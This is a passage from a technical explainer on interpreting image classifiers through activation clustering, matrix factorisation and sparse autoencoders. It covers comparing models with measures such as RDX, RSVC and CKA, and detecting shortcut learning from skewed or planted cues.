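| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF are versions of NMF for layers with negative activations. The researchers interpret 0.54 to mean that, very roughly, half the concepts reappear in a rerun and half are new. The average could also be 0.54 if all the concepts changed somewhat. Either would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to say which concepts a network has learned. The network was the same in every run, whereas in Nguyen and Kornblith's experiment, retraining the network changed the clusters.

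The last row is their remedy, and it relies on k-means. They first reduce the activations to 32,000 cluster centres. Each direction then has to be a weighted average of these centres, apart from a small correction:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where $C$ contains the centres, the weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the correction. This prevents directions from pointing to regions of activation space where there are no images.

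Fel, Lubana and colleagues also tested the several-concepts objection. They made twelve sets of collages, each picture containing four objects from a list of 9 to 20, and gave every method as many directions as there were objects. For each object, they looked for the direction whose coefficient best indicated whether the object was present. Across four networks, k-means was right in 76–77% of cases, the TopK autoencoder in 81–83%, and the archetypal autoencoder without the correction in 95–96%.

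The first two results are worse than they look. If the four objects in a collage are all different, each object is missing from 56% of the pictures when there are 9 objects to choose from and from 80% when there are 20, so always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%. K-means may hardly have beaten this, which is unsurprising because it assigns only one cluster to a picture of four objects. The ordinary autoencoder could use several directions per picture and did only slightly better, so allowing several concepts is not enough to find the right ones.

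One reason is that different dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well. Suppose the probe images show grass alone or a dog on grass, but never a dog alone. The directions "dog" (2, 1, 0) and "grass" (0, 2, 1) fit the activations perfectly. So do "grass" and "dog on grass" (2, 3, 1), which need only one coefficient per image. A method that penalises extra coefficients would therefore favour the second dictionary, although it has no separate direction for dogs.

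Rocchi and colleagues add that automatic interpretability scores can be misleading, since even random dictionaries may score about as well as trained ones. They propose checking whether a non-negative mixture of a few directions from the dictionary can reproduce the direction for a concept that people have labelled. This is a partial test, because the dictionary may contain many other directions that nobody has checked.

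### A direct comparison on sub-concepts

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, used both clustering and sparse autoencoders to divide broad concepts into narrower ones. They started with networks that were trained on labels such as "contains vegetables" and that represent each labelled concept as a vector of 16 numbers. They collected these vectors for the pictures in which the network detected vegetables and looked for sub-concepts such as onions and carrots. They did the same for the pictures in which the network detected no vegetables.

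The clustering program tried different numbers of clusters and kept the one with the best silhouette score. Each cluster, or each direction in the autoencoder, became a candidate sub-concept. Hill and colleagues matched the candidates with labels they had held back, then trained new networks to recognise them. The table gives the average AUROC of these networks (higher is better):

| Pictures | Clustering | Sparse autoencoder |
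|---|---|---|
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Birds | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Computer-generated kitchens | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The methods performed about equally well, and only the difference for birds was clearly larger than the variation between runs. The autoencoder took less computation because it didn't need repeated clustering to find a good number of groups.

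The last two rows fit the several-concepts objection, but the comparison wasn't fair enough to show that the objection explains them. The bird sub-concepts are colours of body parts, and a wing usually has one main colour, so separate clusters suit them. A kitchen can contain onions and carrots together, which the clusters can't represent. But the clustering program used vectors from two networks, one built on CLIP and one on DINOv2, while the autoencoder used only those from the CLIP network. The rules for matching candidates with labels also differed. And these vectors come from networks trained with concept labels, so the result may not carry over to a layer of an ordinary classifier.

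Hill and colleagues also showed 20 people ImageNet pictures with automatically generated names for the autoencoder's sub-concepts. The participants agreed that the picture showed the named thing in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random pictures. Many of the directions therefore had a recognisable meaning, but well over a third of the answers were "no". There was no such test for the clusters.

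### What the top images leave out

The best argument for clusters is that people can inspect them completely. If a cluster of 30 pictures is named "yellow butterflies", anyone who doubts the name can look at all 30. A direction has a coefficient for every picture, and researchers usually show only the pictures with the highest coefficients. For example, CRAFT illustrates a concept with the crops that have the largest coefficients, and Hill and colleagues use examples that strongly activate a sub-concept.

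Top-image lists for single units have the same weakness. A direction whose top images all show dogs' faces might also have small coefficients for thousands of foxes, teddy bears and brown rugs, which could account for most of its use. CRAFT's search for sub-concepts doesn't help, because it starts from the top 10% of crops.

Small clusters are easy to inspect completely, but this advantage over directions shrinks as clusters grow. K-means with 20 clusters on 150,000 pictures puts an average of 7,500 in each cluster, and nobody will look at them all. Researchers can also inspect directions more thoroughly than most papers do by sampling pictures from the whole range of a direction's coefficients, as Fong and Vedaldi did for their combinations of units.

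### Choosing between them

Clustering whole images works well for grouping pictures that belong together, such as when sorting an unfamiliar collection, finding near-duplicates, or separating photographs by properties that exclude one another, like having a white background and being taken at night. It works poorly for finding every picture that contains grass, because many of those pictures will be in clusters based on other features.

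NMF is well suited to studying one class at a time to find which parts of an image affected the classifier's output. Standard NMF needs a layer without negative activations, but modified versions don't. You can use ACE for similar questions, and it gives complete groups of segments to inspect, but its results depend more on how the images are segmented.

Sparse autoencoders are most useful for large collections and networks with thousands of concepts, especially when the concepts occupy small parts of a picture. The directions they find can change with the random seed, so researchers should train them more than once and ignore directions that don't reappear. This also makes them awkward for comparing two models, since a direction may be missing from one dictionary only because of the seed.

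The methods also work in combination. Fel, Boutin and colleagues used NMF to find the concepts for a class, calculated how important each concept was for each picture, and grouped the pictures by their most important concept. For lemons, this was the texture of the peel in 90% of pictures. When it was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The method also showed that the network had mistaken an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape. Each picture still belongs to one group, but the grouping is based on what affected the network's answer.

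## How can two models be compared through their clusters?

Two models can be compared by running both on the same probe images and clustering each model's activations separately. Each cluster is then a list of images, which makes it easy to compare one model's clusters with the other's. The activation vectors can't be compared directly because the units of two networks don't correspond. The last block of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, for example, while many vision transformers have 768, so one model's vector can't be subtracted from the other's. Even when two networks share an architecture, there is no reason to expect unit 5 to represent the same thing in both if their training started from different random weights.

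### Matching clusters by the images they share

Suppose model A puts images 1 to 6 in one cluster. In model B, images 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 form one cluster and images 5, 6, 7 and 8 form another. The Jaccard overlap measures how well two clusters $P$ and $Q$ match:

$$J(P,Q) = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P \cup Q|}$$

This is the intersection over union from *Network Dissection*, computed on lists of images instead of areas. A's cluster and B's first cluster share four images and contain seven different images in total, so their overlap is 4/7, or 0.57. The overlap with B's second cluster is 2/8, or 0.25, so B's first cluster is the better match.

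The images that the two models group differently can be more informative than the score. If images 1 to 4 show butterflies on flowers and images 5 and 6 show butterflies on bare ground, model B may be separating backgrounds that model A ignores.

A low overlap can also mean that one model has finer clusters. If B had split A's cluster into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, each half would score 0.5 even though the two clusterings would be consistent. Such splits are probably common because leaf selection produces many small clusters. Checking what share of each small cluster lies inside the large one, here 100%, helps identify them.

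The adjusted Rand index compares two complete groupings. It counts pairs of images:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{T - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_A + P_B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{P_A P_B}{P}$$

$P_A$ and $P_B$ are the numbers of pairs that models A and B each put in the same cluster, $T$ is the number of pairs that share a cluster in both models, and $P$ is the total number of pairs. $E$ is the value of $T$ expected by chance.

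To complete the example, suppose model A puts images 7, 8 and 9 in a second cluster. Then $P_A$ is 18, $P_B$ is 16, $T$ is 8 and $P$ is 36. $E$ is 18 × 16/36 = 8, so the index is 0. Although the overlap was 0.57, chance alone would produce this much agreement with two large clusters and only nine images.

If we add eleven images that both models put in a third cluster, the index rises to 0.80, even though the models disagree about the first nine images exactly as before. The index depends on all the images in the collection, so it can't replace looking at individual matches.

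HDBSCAN also makes comparison harder because it leaves many images unassigned. Treating these as one cluster would make two models seem to agree just because the same images were left out for both. Dropping them can leave very little to compare. Tuononen's group found that HDBSCAN assigned at most 27% of the images for a ResNet-50. If it assigned that share for each of two models, independently, only about 7% of the images would be in a cluster for both.

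Any score also needs a baseline. Nguyen and Kornblith found low adjusted Rand indices at most layers between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A low score between a ResNet and a transformer is therefore weak evidence of an architectural difference unless two training runs of the same network score clearly higher.

### Indigo buntings in three networks

Bäuerle and colleagues compared models by eye, without an overlap score. They took pictures that the networks had labelled "indigo bunting", a small blue songbird, and looked for clusters containing them in three networks trained on ImageNet:

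| Network | Clusters containing the pictures |
|---|---|
| Inception V3 | In many layers: uniform backgrounds, then blue birds, then indigo buntings |
| ResNet-50 V2 | In two layers only, with no cluster of blue birds |
| ResNet-50 | No cluster of blue birds or of plain backgrounds |

In Inception V3's final layer, every picture in the indigo bunting cluster was correctly classified. The corresponding ResNet-50 clusters included other species of bird. The researchers conclude that the more advanced the model, the more it builds up its classification from early layers, and suggest that this might be related to its accuracy.

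One class is weak evidence for that conclusion. The paper's sulphur butterfly example suggests the opposite, since Inception V3 and ResNet-50 had similar clusters for that class.

They also didn't test whether a missing cluster means a missing concept. Their usual sample of ImageNet contains about a dozen pictures per class, and a cluster needs five. ResNet-50 might represent blue birds well but place only four of them close together, with the others slightly too far away. A classifier trained on the layer's activations to tell blue birds from other birds could show whether the activations contain that information.

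Bäuerle and colleagues also found more clusters in ResNet-50 V2 than in ResNet-50, which has the same number of weights but is less accurate. They speculate that V2 has learned more or that the change in architecture is responsible. The second explanation is quite plausible, because V2 applies its activation functions at a different point in each block. Its blocks can output negative values, which the original's can't, and this difference alone could change which images lie close together. The researchers say that their clusters are unsuitable for evaluating a model quantitatively.

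### What a single similarity score leaves out

Most comparisons of networks don't use clusters. They reduce two tables of activations to one number, and a common choice is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert_F}$$

where $A$ and $B$ have one row per image and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average. The score is 1 if the images have the same arrangement in both models, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. The two models can have different numbers of units.

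CKA doesn't show which concepts two models share. Suppose four pictures show a red car, a blue car, a red bird and a blue bird. Model A has one unit for colour, with values (1, −1, 1, −1), and one for the kind of object, with values (1, 1, −1, −1). Model B has only the colour unit and can't separate cars from birds, while model C has only the object unit and can't separate red from blue. The CKA between A and B is $16/(4\sqrt{2} \times 4)$, or 0.71, and the CKA between A and C is the same.

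*Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) makes the same criticism, that CKA doesn't identify where two representations differ. The score is still useful for comparing many pairs of layers quickly, but a researcher can't use it to choose which pictures to look at.

### Clustering the differences

Clustering each model separately can miss differences too. Suppose model A places sparrows slightly apart from finches, while model B mixes them, and both place all birds far from all cars. An algorithm set to find two clusters returns birds and cars for both models. Every cluster then has a perfect match, and the adjusted Rand index is 1.

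*Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) therefore compares the models first and clusters afterwards. Its method, RDX, looks for groups of images that are close together in one model but not in the other.

For each image, the program ranks all the other images by Euclidean distance, with the nearest ranked 1. It does this separately for each model and uses the ranks instead of the distances, so the two models can be compared even if one has larger activations or more units.

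**Comparing the ranks.** A change of 100 places matters more for a near neighbour than for a distant one. The formula therefore divides the change by the smaller of the two ranks:

$$G_{ij} = \tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{r^A_{ij} - r^B_{ij}}{\min(r^A_{ij},\, r^B_{ij})}\right)$$

Here $r^A_{ij}$ is the rank of image $j$ among the neighbours of image $i$ in model A, and $\gamma$ is 0.05 or 0.1. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A negative value means the two images are closer in A than in B.

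The program then converts each difference into an affinity, $F_{ij} = e^{-\beta G_{ij}}$, with $\beta$ = 5. With $\gamma$ = 0.1, this gives:

| Rank in A | Rank in B | Difference | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | −1.00 | 148 |
| 10 | 30 | −0.20 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 600 | −0.02 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Image $j$ can be the nearest neighbour of image $i$ while $i$ is only the fortieth-nearest neighbour of $j$, so the program averages the affinities in the two directions.

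Spectral clustering treats the images as points joined by links, where the strength of each link is the affinity between the two images. It aims to divide the images into groups by cutting only weak links, without making the groups too unequal in size. The groups tend to contain images that model A places together and model B doesn't.

Images that both models arrange in the same way have affinities near 1, and they must also be assigned to a group. The program therefore forms one more group than the user chooses to see, then discards the group with the lowest average affinity.

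A group may contain hundreds of images. For each one, the program adds up its strongest links to other images in the group. It then shows the image with the highest total and its neighbours in a grid of nine. Kondapaneni and colleagues define the concept as this grid, so the concept includes no weaker examples beyond the images shown.

The method is not symmetric. To see which groups exist only in B, the user swaps the models and runs it again.

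RDX always returns the number of grids the user asked for, even if the two models are identical. In that case, every difference would be 0 and every affinity 1, but the program would still divide the images and display some of them. A user therefore needs to check that a grid shows a real difference. Kondapaneni and colleagues measure this with the binary success rate, the share of image pairs in the grids that have a lower rank in A than in B. A grid of nine images has 72 pairs if each pair is counted in both directions. If 54 of these have a lower rank in A, the success rate is 75%, compared with about 50% for randomly chosen images.

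### A known difference between two digit classifiers

The first test used a small convolutional network trained only on the MNIST digits 3, 5 and 8. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared an early version of the network (94% accurate) with the final version (98% accurate). They ran RDX and three other methods on 1,500 images and set each to produce three groups per model.

Non-negative matrix factorisation produced almost the same pictures for both versions of the network. The program displays the images with the largest coefficients, and these are clear, typical digits that both versions handle well. K-means failed to distinguish the versions for a similar reason, since the images nearest to the cluster centres were practically the same. The sparse autoencoder was misleading, because its groups looked more mixed for the better network than for the worse one.

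RDX found handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s that look alike, which the early version placed close together and the final version did not. It also found groups of difficult 3s and difficult 5s that only the final version kept together, but no such group of 8s. This fits a separate check, in which simple classifiers trained on the two versions' activations agreed on 98% of the 8s but only 95% of the 3s and 5s.

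The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. The sparse autoencoder had only three directions, one for each group the researchers wanted to display, which is far fewer than usual. For k-means, they looked only at the most central images. If they had matched the clusters by shared images, as in the example with images 1 to 9, and listed the images that changed cluster, they would probably have found many of the confusing digits. So the test shows that typical examples don't reveal the differences between similar models, but it doesn't rule out finding those differences in separate clusterings.

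### Planted differences

In further tests, Kondapaneni and colleagues deliberately trained networks to differ. They trained one MNIST network with every 5 labelled as a 3, and another with every 9 labelled as a 4. They also trained two networks on images that included flipped digits, which kept their original labels for one network and got new labels for the other. A network trained to label a flipped 7 as a 7 should place flipped and unflipped 7s closer together than a network trained to give them different labels.

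RDX recovered the expected differences. For the vertical flips, it showed normal and flipped 6s, 7s and 9s mixed together in the first network, and unmixed groups such as flipped 2s and flipped 5s in the second. When the network that had learned to call every 9 a 4 was compared with an unmodified network, k-means and matrix factorisation each produced six grids, only one of which was related to the planted difference.

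The other set of tests used CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Each image's vector contained a network's scores for 112 attributes that people had defined, such as "spotted wing". The researchers deleted one attribute and compared the remaining 111 with the full set, which is a demanding test because the two versions differed by only one number per image. When they deleted "spotted wing", RDX found groups in the reduced version that mixed birds with and without spots, while its groups for the full version showed mostly spotted wings. Matrix factorisation returned groups of yellow birds, seabirds and black birds for both versions.

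RDX had a higher success rate than the other methods in all the experiments, but that result is weak evidence on its own. RDX builds its groups from differences in rank, which the success rate also counts. The researchers also chose $\gamma$ by trying several values on one comparison from each set of experiments and keeping the value with the best success rate. The other methods never had access to both models at once.

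A high success rate doesn't guarantee a useful grid either. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared the normal version of RDX, which uses ranks, with one that uses rescaled distances. For one pair of digit networks, the two versions had success rates of 0.82 and 0.88, though the paper's table and text differ on which version had which score. All three grids from the rank version showed the planted difference, but only one grid from the other version did. The researchers recommend using the success rate only alongside the pictures.

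The pictures are therefore the main evidence. They are fairly convincing, since a grid of flipped and unflipped 7s is hard to misread, but the researchers knew what they had planted when they judged the pictures. A stronger test would be to show the grids to people who didn't know and ask them what the difference was.

### DINO and DINOv2

Kondapaneni's group also compared models whose differences nobody knew in advance. One pair was DINOv2 and its predecessor DINO, both trained on images without labels. The images used for comparison came from four sets of similar ImageNet classes, such as gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, with 500 images from each class.

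Two models can contain the same information in different arrangements. If one gives more weight to colour and the other to shape, an image's neighbours will differ between them even though both represent colour and shape. The researchers therefore ran each comparison twice, once as described and once after aligning the models with a linear transformation of one model's activations, learned to maximise their CKA with the other's. Any difference that remains after alignment is more likely to be fundamental. For one pair of models, a group of maples in autumn colours disappeared after alignment, so both models could represent it, but one gave it less weight.

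For the primates, the groups specific to DINOv2 mostly followed the kind of animal, such as tan gibbons, gibbons with white cheeks, and siamangs in various surroundings. Those specific to DINO more often followed the scene, with groups for siamangs lying on grass, distant animals among branches, animals behind fences, and blurred pictures taken from videos or through glass. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that DINO is more sensitive to the background.

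If so, the background hardly affected how well a simple classifier could identify the animals. Linear classifiers trained on the models' activations correctly identified 91.8% of the primates with DINO and 92.1% with DINOv2. The difference was larger for mittens, socks and Christmas stockings, at 93.3% with DINO and 96.5% with DINOv2.

The other pair was CLIP and a version of CLIP trained further on iNaturalist, a website where people upload photographs of wildlife. On four species of maple, the further training raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 75.2% to 79.6%. In the five grids specific to the retrained model, 43 of 45 pictures belonged to the most common species in their grid, compared with 25 of 45 for the original CLIP.

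Only some of these groups corresponded to a difference in the classifiers' answers. One grid showed young, bushy trees near rocks and water, mostly silver maples. The classifier for the retrained model classified eight of the nine pictures correctly, and the one for CLIP classified four correctly. Both classifiers did reasonably well on two other grids, of red and silver maples with autumn colours. Kondapaneni and colleagues say that more work is needed to link the differences that RDX finds to differences in performance.

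*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) provides some evidence of such a link, although it compares neighbours without forming clusters. For each of 10,000 images, it found the 50 nearest neighbours among the ImageNet training images, separately with CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained with labels. An image's agreement score is the average share of neighbours that CLIP has in common with each of the other two models. Linear classifiers for the three models were all correct on 24.1% of images with scores below 0.10 and on 68.3% of images with scores of at least 0.40.

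This is a large difference, but disagreement about neighbours may not cause the errors, since a blurred or unusual picture could easily produce both. The result still suggests that images on which several models disagree about the neighbours are good candidates for a person to check. The agreement score can be used to find them because it needs no labels for the new images.

RDX has limits of its own. It stores a rank for every pair of images, so 5,000 images need 25 million ranks and 100,000 would need 10 billion. The researchers have not tried it on more than about 5,000. A grid of nine pictures is also less suited to a property that varies by degrees, such as roundness, which would be split across several grids.

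*Representational Difference Distillation* later applied the same calculation to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The method uses RDX's ranks and difference formula to find the images on which the two networks disagree, gives these images more or less weight in training, and selects pairs of images to contrast with each other. It repeats the calculation periodically as the learning network changes.

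### Testing whether a concept is really missing

When a group appears in only one model, the other model may lack the concept, or it may have the information without grouping the images by it, as with the missing cluster of blue birds. The same three researchers worked on this problem in an earlier method, RSVC (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025, *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*). RSVC begins with CRAFT's procedure of cutting the pictures of a class into pieces and factorising their activations, which it does separately for each model, with ten concepts per class.

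The simplest next step would be to match concepts whose coefficients rise and fall together over the same pieces. But a poor match doesn't prove that one model lacks a concept, and the same is true when matching clusters. If one model's factorisation has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, and the other's has separate concepts for ears and snouts, neither of the separate concepts will match the combined one well, even though both models represent ears and snouts.

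RSVC instead tries to predict each concept of model 1 from all of model 2's activations:

$$\hat U_1 = A_2 W$$

$A_2$ contains model 2's activations for the pieces. A program learns the weights $W$ that bring the predicted coefficients $\hat U_1$ as close as possible to $U_1$, the real coefficients of model 1's concepts. A penalty on large weights keeps the program from using unnecessary units. The similarity score is the correlation between predicted and real coefficients on new pictures. A high score means that model 2 contains the information in some form, even if none of its own concepts matches.

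To check this, the researchers trained two ResNet-18 networks on photographs of birds and added a small pink square to some of them. In the first network's training pictures, the square appeared on 70% of those showing one duck, the common eider, so it was a useful clue. In the second network's, it appeared on half the pictures of every species and was useless. One of the first network's eider concepts responded strongly to the square. The second network's activations could not predict this concept, with a similarity of about 0, but they predicted two other eider concepts very well: the bird's black and white pattern and the water behind it.

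In comparisons between ordinary networks, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, but a few had a low similarity even though they were important to the network's answers. One example comes from comparing a ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, both about 80% accurate on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from the transformer were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people, which suggests that the transformer had no separate feature for the lifting hands.

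Kondapaneni and colleagues also tested whether such differences affect the network's output. They replaced one concept's real coefficients with those predicted from the other model, rebuilt the activations, and ran the rest of the network. The lower the similarity, the more the output changed, but only for concepts that were already important. This is stronger evidence than RDX provides, because it links a difference between two models to the output of one of them.

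They also provide the kind of baseline that the indigo bunting comparison lacks. They fine-tuned DINO on bird photographs twice, with different random seeds, and the average similarity between the two resulting models was 0.89. The average similarity between DINO and MAE, a transformer that learned to fill in hidden parts of images, was 0.80. So the original training method made more difference than the seed. However, both copies of DINO started from the same trained weights, which probably made them more alike than two networks trained from scratch.

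The researchers trained two ResNet-18 networks from scratch with different seeds and reported that the networks' concepts were highly similar. Nguyen and Kornblith, by contrast, found that retrained networks group images quite differently. The studies used different networks and data, but the results would be compatible even without those differences, because RSVC measures what information the activations contain, while the adjusted Rand index measures how the images are grouped.

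The same kind of prediction could settle the question about blue birds. A researcher could train a linear model on ResNet-50's activations to predict which pictures belong to Inception V3's blue-bird cluster. If it succeeded on new pictures, ResNet-50's activations would contain the information without forming a blue-bird cluster. If it failed, the concept might still be there in a form that a linear model can't detect.

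### One set of concepts for several models

Matching is unnecessary if the models share a set of concepts from the start. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single sparse autoencoder on three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match pictures with captions), and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels.

Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into coefficients, and its own dictionary, which turns coefficients back into activations. But concept 12 has to mean the same thing for all three. At each training step, the program picks one model $i$ at random, calculates the coefficients from its activations, and uses them to rebuild the activations of every model:

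$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F$$

where $\Psi^{(i)}$ is the encoder of model $i$, $D^{(j)}$ is the dictionary of model $j$ and $M$ is the number of models. A coefficient calculated from DINOv2 therefore helps to reduce the error only if it also says something about SigLIP and the transformer.

The autoencoder had 6,144 concepts. To see how widely the models share them, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how many image patches activate each concept in each model and calculated an entropy:

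$$H_k = \sum_{i} s_{ik}\,\frac{\ln(1/s_{ik})}{\ln M}$$

where $s_{ik}$ is model $i$'s share of all the activations of concept $k$, and a share of 0 adds nothing to the sum. If a concept is active on 600 patches in each model, its entropy is 1. If it is active on 900 patches in two of the models and never in the third, its entropy is 0.63, and if only one model ever activates it, 0. More than a thousand concepts had an entropy of about 1. Another large group lay around 0.6, and very few lay below 0.2.

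Models with equal counts can still respond to different patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often all three activate a concept together. The three models did so in more than half of cases for roughly the hundred most important concepts, where importance is how much a concept contributes to rebuilding the activations. The correlation between importance and the number of joint activations was 0.63 across all concepts and 0.89 among those with at least a thousand joint activations. The researchers conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

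Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. A concept that is active on many patches has a higher average coefficient, so it is more important by this measure, and it also has more chances to be active in all three models. The researchers point out that the training also favours shared concepts, because these reduce the error for every model at once. The results show that the three models have much in common, but probably overstate how much of each model is shared.

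The researchers also compared the shared concepts with those from autoencoders trained on one model at a time. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.5, and found matches for 38% of the concepts in the transformer, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP. They take the low figures as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But Fel, Lubana and colleagues found that two runs of an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same model also disagree considerably. Without a second run of the separate autoencoders, we can't tell how much of the mismatch is due to joint training.

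The few concepts with low entropy are the most interesting for comparing models. Those active only in DINOv2 include lines converging towards a vanishing point, views tilted to one side, and the corners and top faces of boxes. DINOv2 is trained to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture, which may explain its sensitivity to viewpoint. Some concepts specific to SigLIP combine things with their written names, such as pictures of stars and the word "star".

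The other two models' encoders didn't activate the perspective concept, but as with missing clusters, this doesn't prove that the models have no information about perspective. Finding out whether they do would take a prediction test like the one in RSVC. The shared autoencoder took about three days to train on one graphics processor, covers only the last layer of each model, and would have to be trained again to add a fourth model. RDX needs no training and compared two sets of 5,000 vectors in about 33 seconds.

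## How do clusters reveal shortcuts and skewed training data?

A cluster from a late block of ResNet-50 V2 led Bäuerle and colleagues to find that almost all of ImageNet's tench photographs show a person with the fish. Some clusters in the network's final layer also contained only fish in people's hands.

A network trained on these tench photographs could learn a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. For "tench", the cue might be hands, a waterproof jacket or a grassy bank. Test accuracy is unlikely to reveal the shortcut, because test pictures usually come from the same sources as training pictures and contain the same cues.

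The cluster only prompted the discovery of the skew. If the researchers used their usual sample, it contained only about a dozen tench. The evidence for the skew comes from the training pictures they looked at afterwards and from two earlier reports they cite: the paper on Summit and a 2020 post by Janelle Shane on AI Weirdness.

The 2022 paper's evidence on bias is qualitative, although its conclusion calls the work "a quantitative analysis". The tench is the only skewed class it reports, and it gives no count of pictures with and without people.

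### Skewed data and reliance on the skew

A skew in the data doesn't prove that the network relies on it. Bäuerle and colleagues say only that the network might have learned the context instead of the fish. The same cluster could have formed even if people had no effect on the answer "tench". Many other ImageNet pictures contain people, so a late layer may well have units for hands and faces. Those units would give pictures of anglers similar activation vectors, however much weight the final layer gave the units. If people hold up other species in the pictures too, the network can't use their hands to tell a tench from a salmon.

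Testing whether the network relies on a cue requires breaking the link between the cue and the label, for example by erasing the person from each tench photograph. If the network recognises 90 of 100 tench before the change and 85 after it, it depends mostly on the fish. If it recognises only 30 afterwards, it depends heavily on the person, provided that erasing an equally large piece of background has little effect on recognition. Another test is to show the network photographs of people holding other objects and count how often it labels the photographs "tench". Bäuerle and colleagues report neither test.

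Underwater photographs of tench would be easier to obtain than edited ones, but they also differ in colour, lighting and angle, any of which could lower the accuracy.

### Red and blue patches

Kroeger and Bindschaedler avoided this difficulty by planting the shortcut themselves. They added red patches to CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and blue patches to pictures of dogs, so that 90% of the training pictures had the patch that matched their label. Randomising the patch colours cut the network's accuracy from 96.5% to 54%.

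The other 10% of pictures seem to have had patches in random colours. If so, a network that used only the patch would score about 95% on the ordinary test, 90% from the reliable patches and 5% from lucky guesses on the rest. It would score 50% if every patch had a random colour. The actual network's measured scores are only slightly higher, so it had learned very little about cats and dogs.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered the activations of 10,000 pictures at four layers. Nearly all the pictures followed one of three cluster paths:

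| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few in other colours |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Many colours |

Where patch colour and animal conflicted, the clusters grouped the pictures by colour. Of the 52 cats grouped with the dogs on the blue path, at least 50 had a blue patch, because only two pictures on that path had a red one. Likewise, at least 36 of the 41 dogs on the red path had a red patch.

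Weighted purity, which measures how well the paths match the labels, was 0.96 on the ordinary test pictures and 0.54 on those with random colours. These figures almost equal the accuracies, as expected if the patch colour determines both the path and the answer. The fall in accuracy is therefore the main evidence that the network relies on the patch, and the fall in purity adds little to it.

Two other methods gave the same result. Even with random colours, more than 90% of the training images nearest to a red-patched image also had a red patch, at every layer examined. Heatmaps of the pixels that most affected the answer highlighted the red and blue patches and largely left out the animals.

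### From a planted patch to a subtle cue

The experiment shows that clusters can reveal a shortcut when it's the main thing a network has learned. It is much weaker evidence that they can reveal subtle cues, because the patch was a block of bright colour, the two main colours split most of the data into halves, and the researchers knew what to look for.

Even here, the result depended on the number of clusters. Pictures with patches in unusual colours shared their first three clusters with the red-patched pictures and separated from them only in the final layer. If that layer had been given two clusters, the obvious choice for two labels, these 847 pictures would have joined the red or the blue group.

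A cue can also decide the answer while hardly changing the distances between pictures. Suppose a layer has 2,048 rescaled units, and one of them goes from 0 to 1 when a picture contains a watermark. Two pictures typically differ by 0.1 on each of the other units. If neither has the watermark, the distance between them is

$$\sqrt{2047 \times 0.1^2} \approx 4.52$$

If only one has it, the distance is

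$$\sqrt{2047 \times 0.1^2 + 1^2} \approx 4.63$$

This is only about 2% more, so the watermark would probably not produce its own cluster. But the final layer's weight on that one unit could still be large enough to determine the predicted class.

Even if a cluster forms, people may not recognise the cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a network that detected pneumonia from hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays, and others that detected cancer from how a particular laboratory stained its samples. Someone looking at a cluster of X-rays from one hospital might not notice that they all come from there. Listing the hospital and scanner next to each picture, where known, would help.

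The background colours on the CelebA hair-colour paths are a more realistic cue than a red square, but Kroeger and Bindschaedler didn't alter them to test whether the classifier relied on them.

### Clustering what affected each answer

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) use spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps instead of activations. Each heatmap shows how much every part of a picture contributed to the classifier's answer. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but took its answers from its trainer's reactions.

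The maps come from a procedure called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score for one label, such as "horse", and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the pixels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, the part of the score assigned to it, and $z_{ij}$ is how much neuron $i$ in the previous layer contributed to neuron $j$. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two neurons contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the original score.

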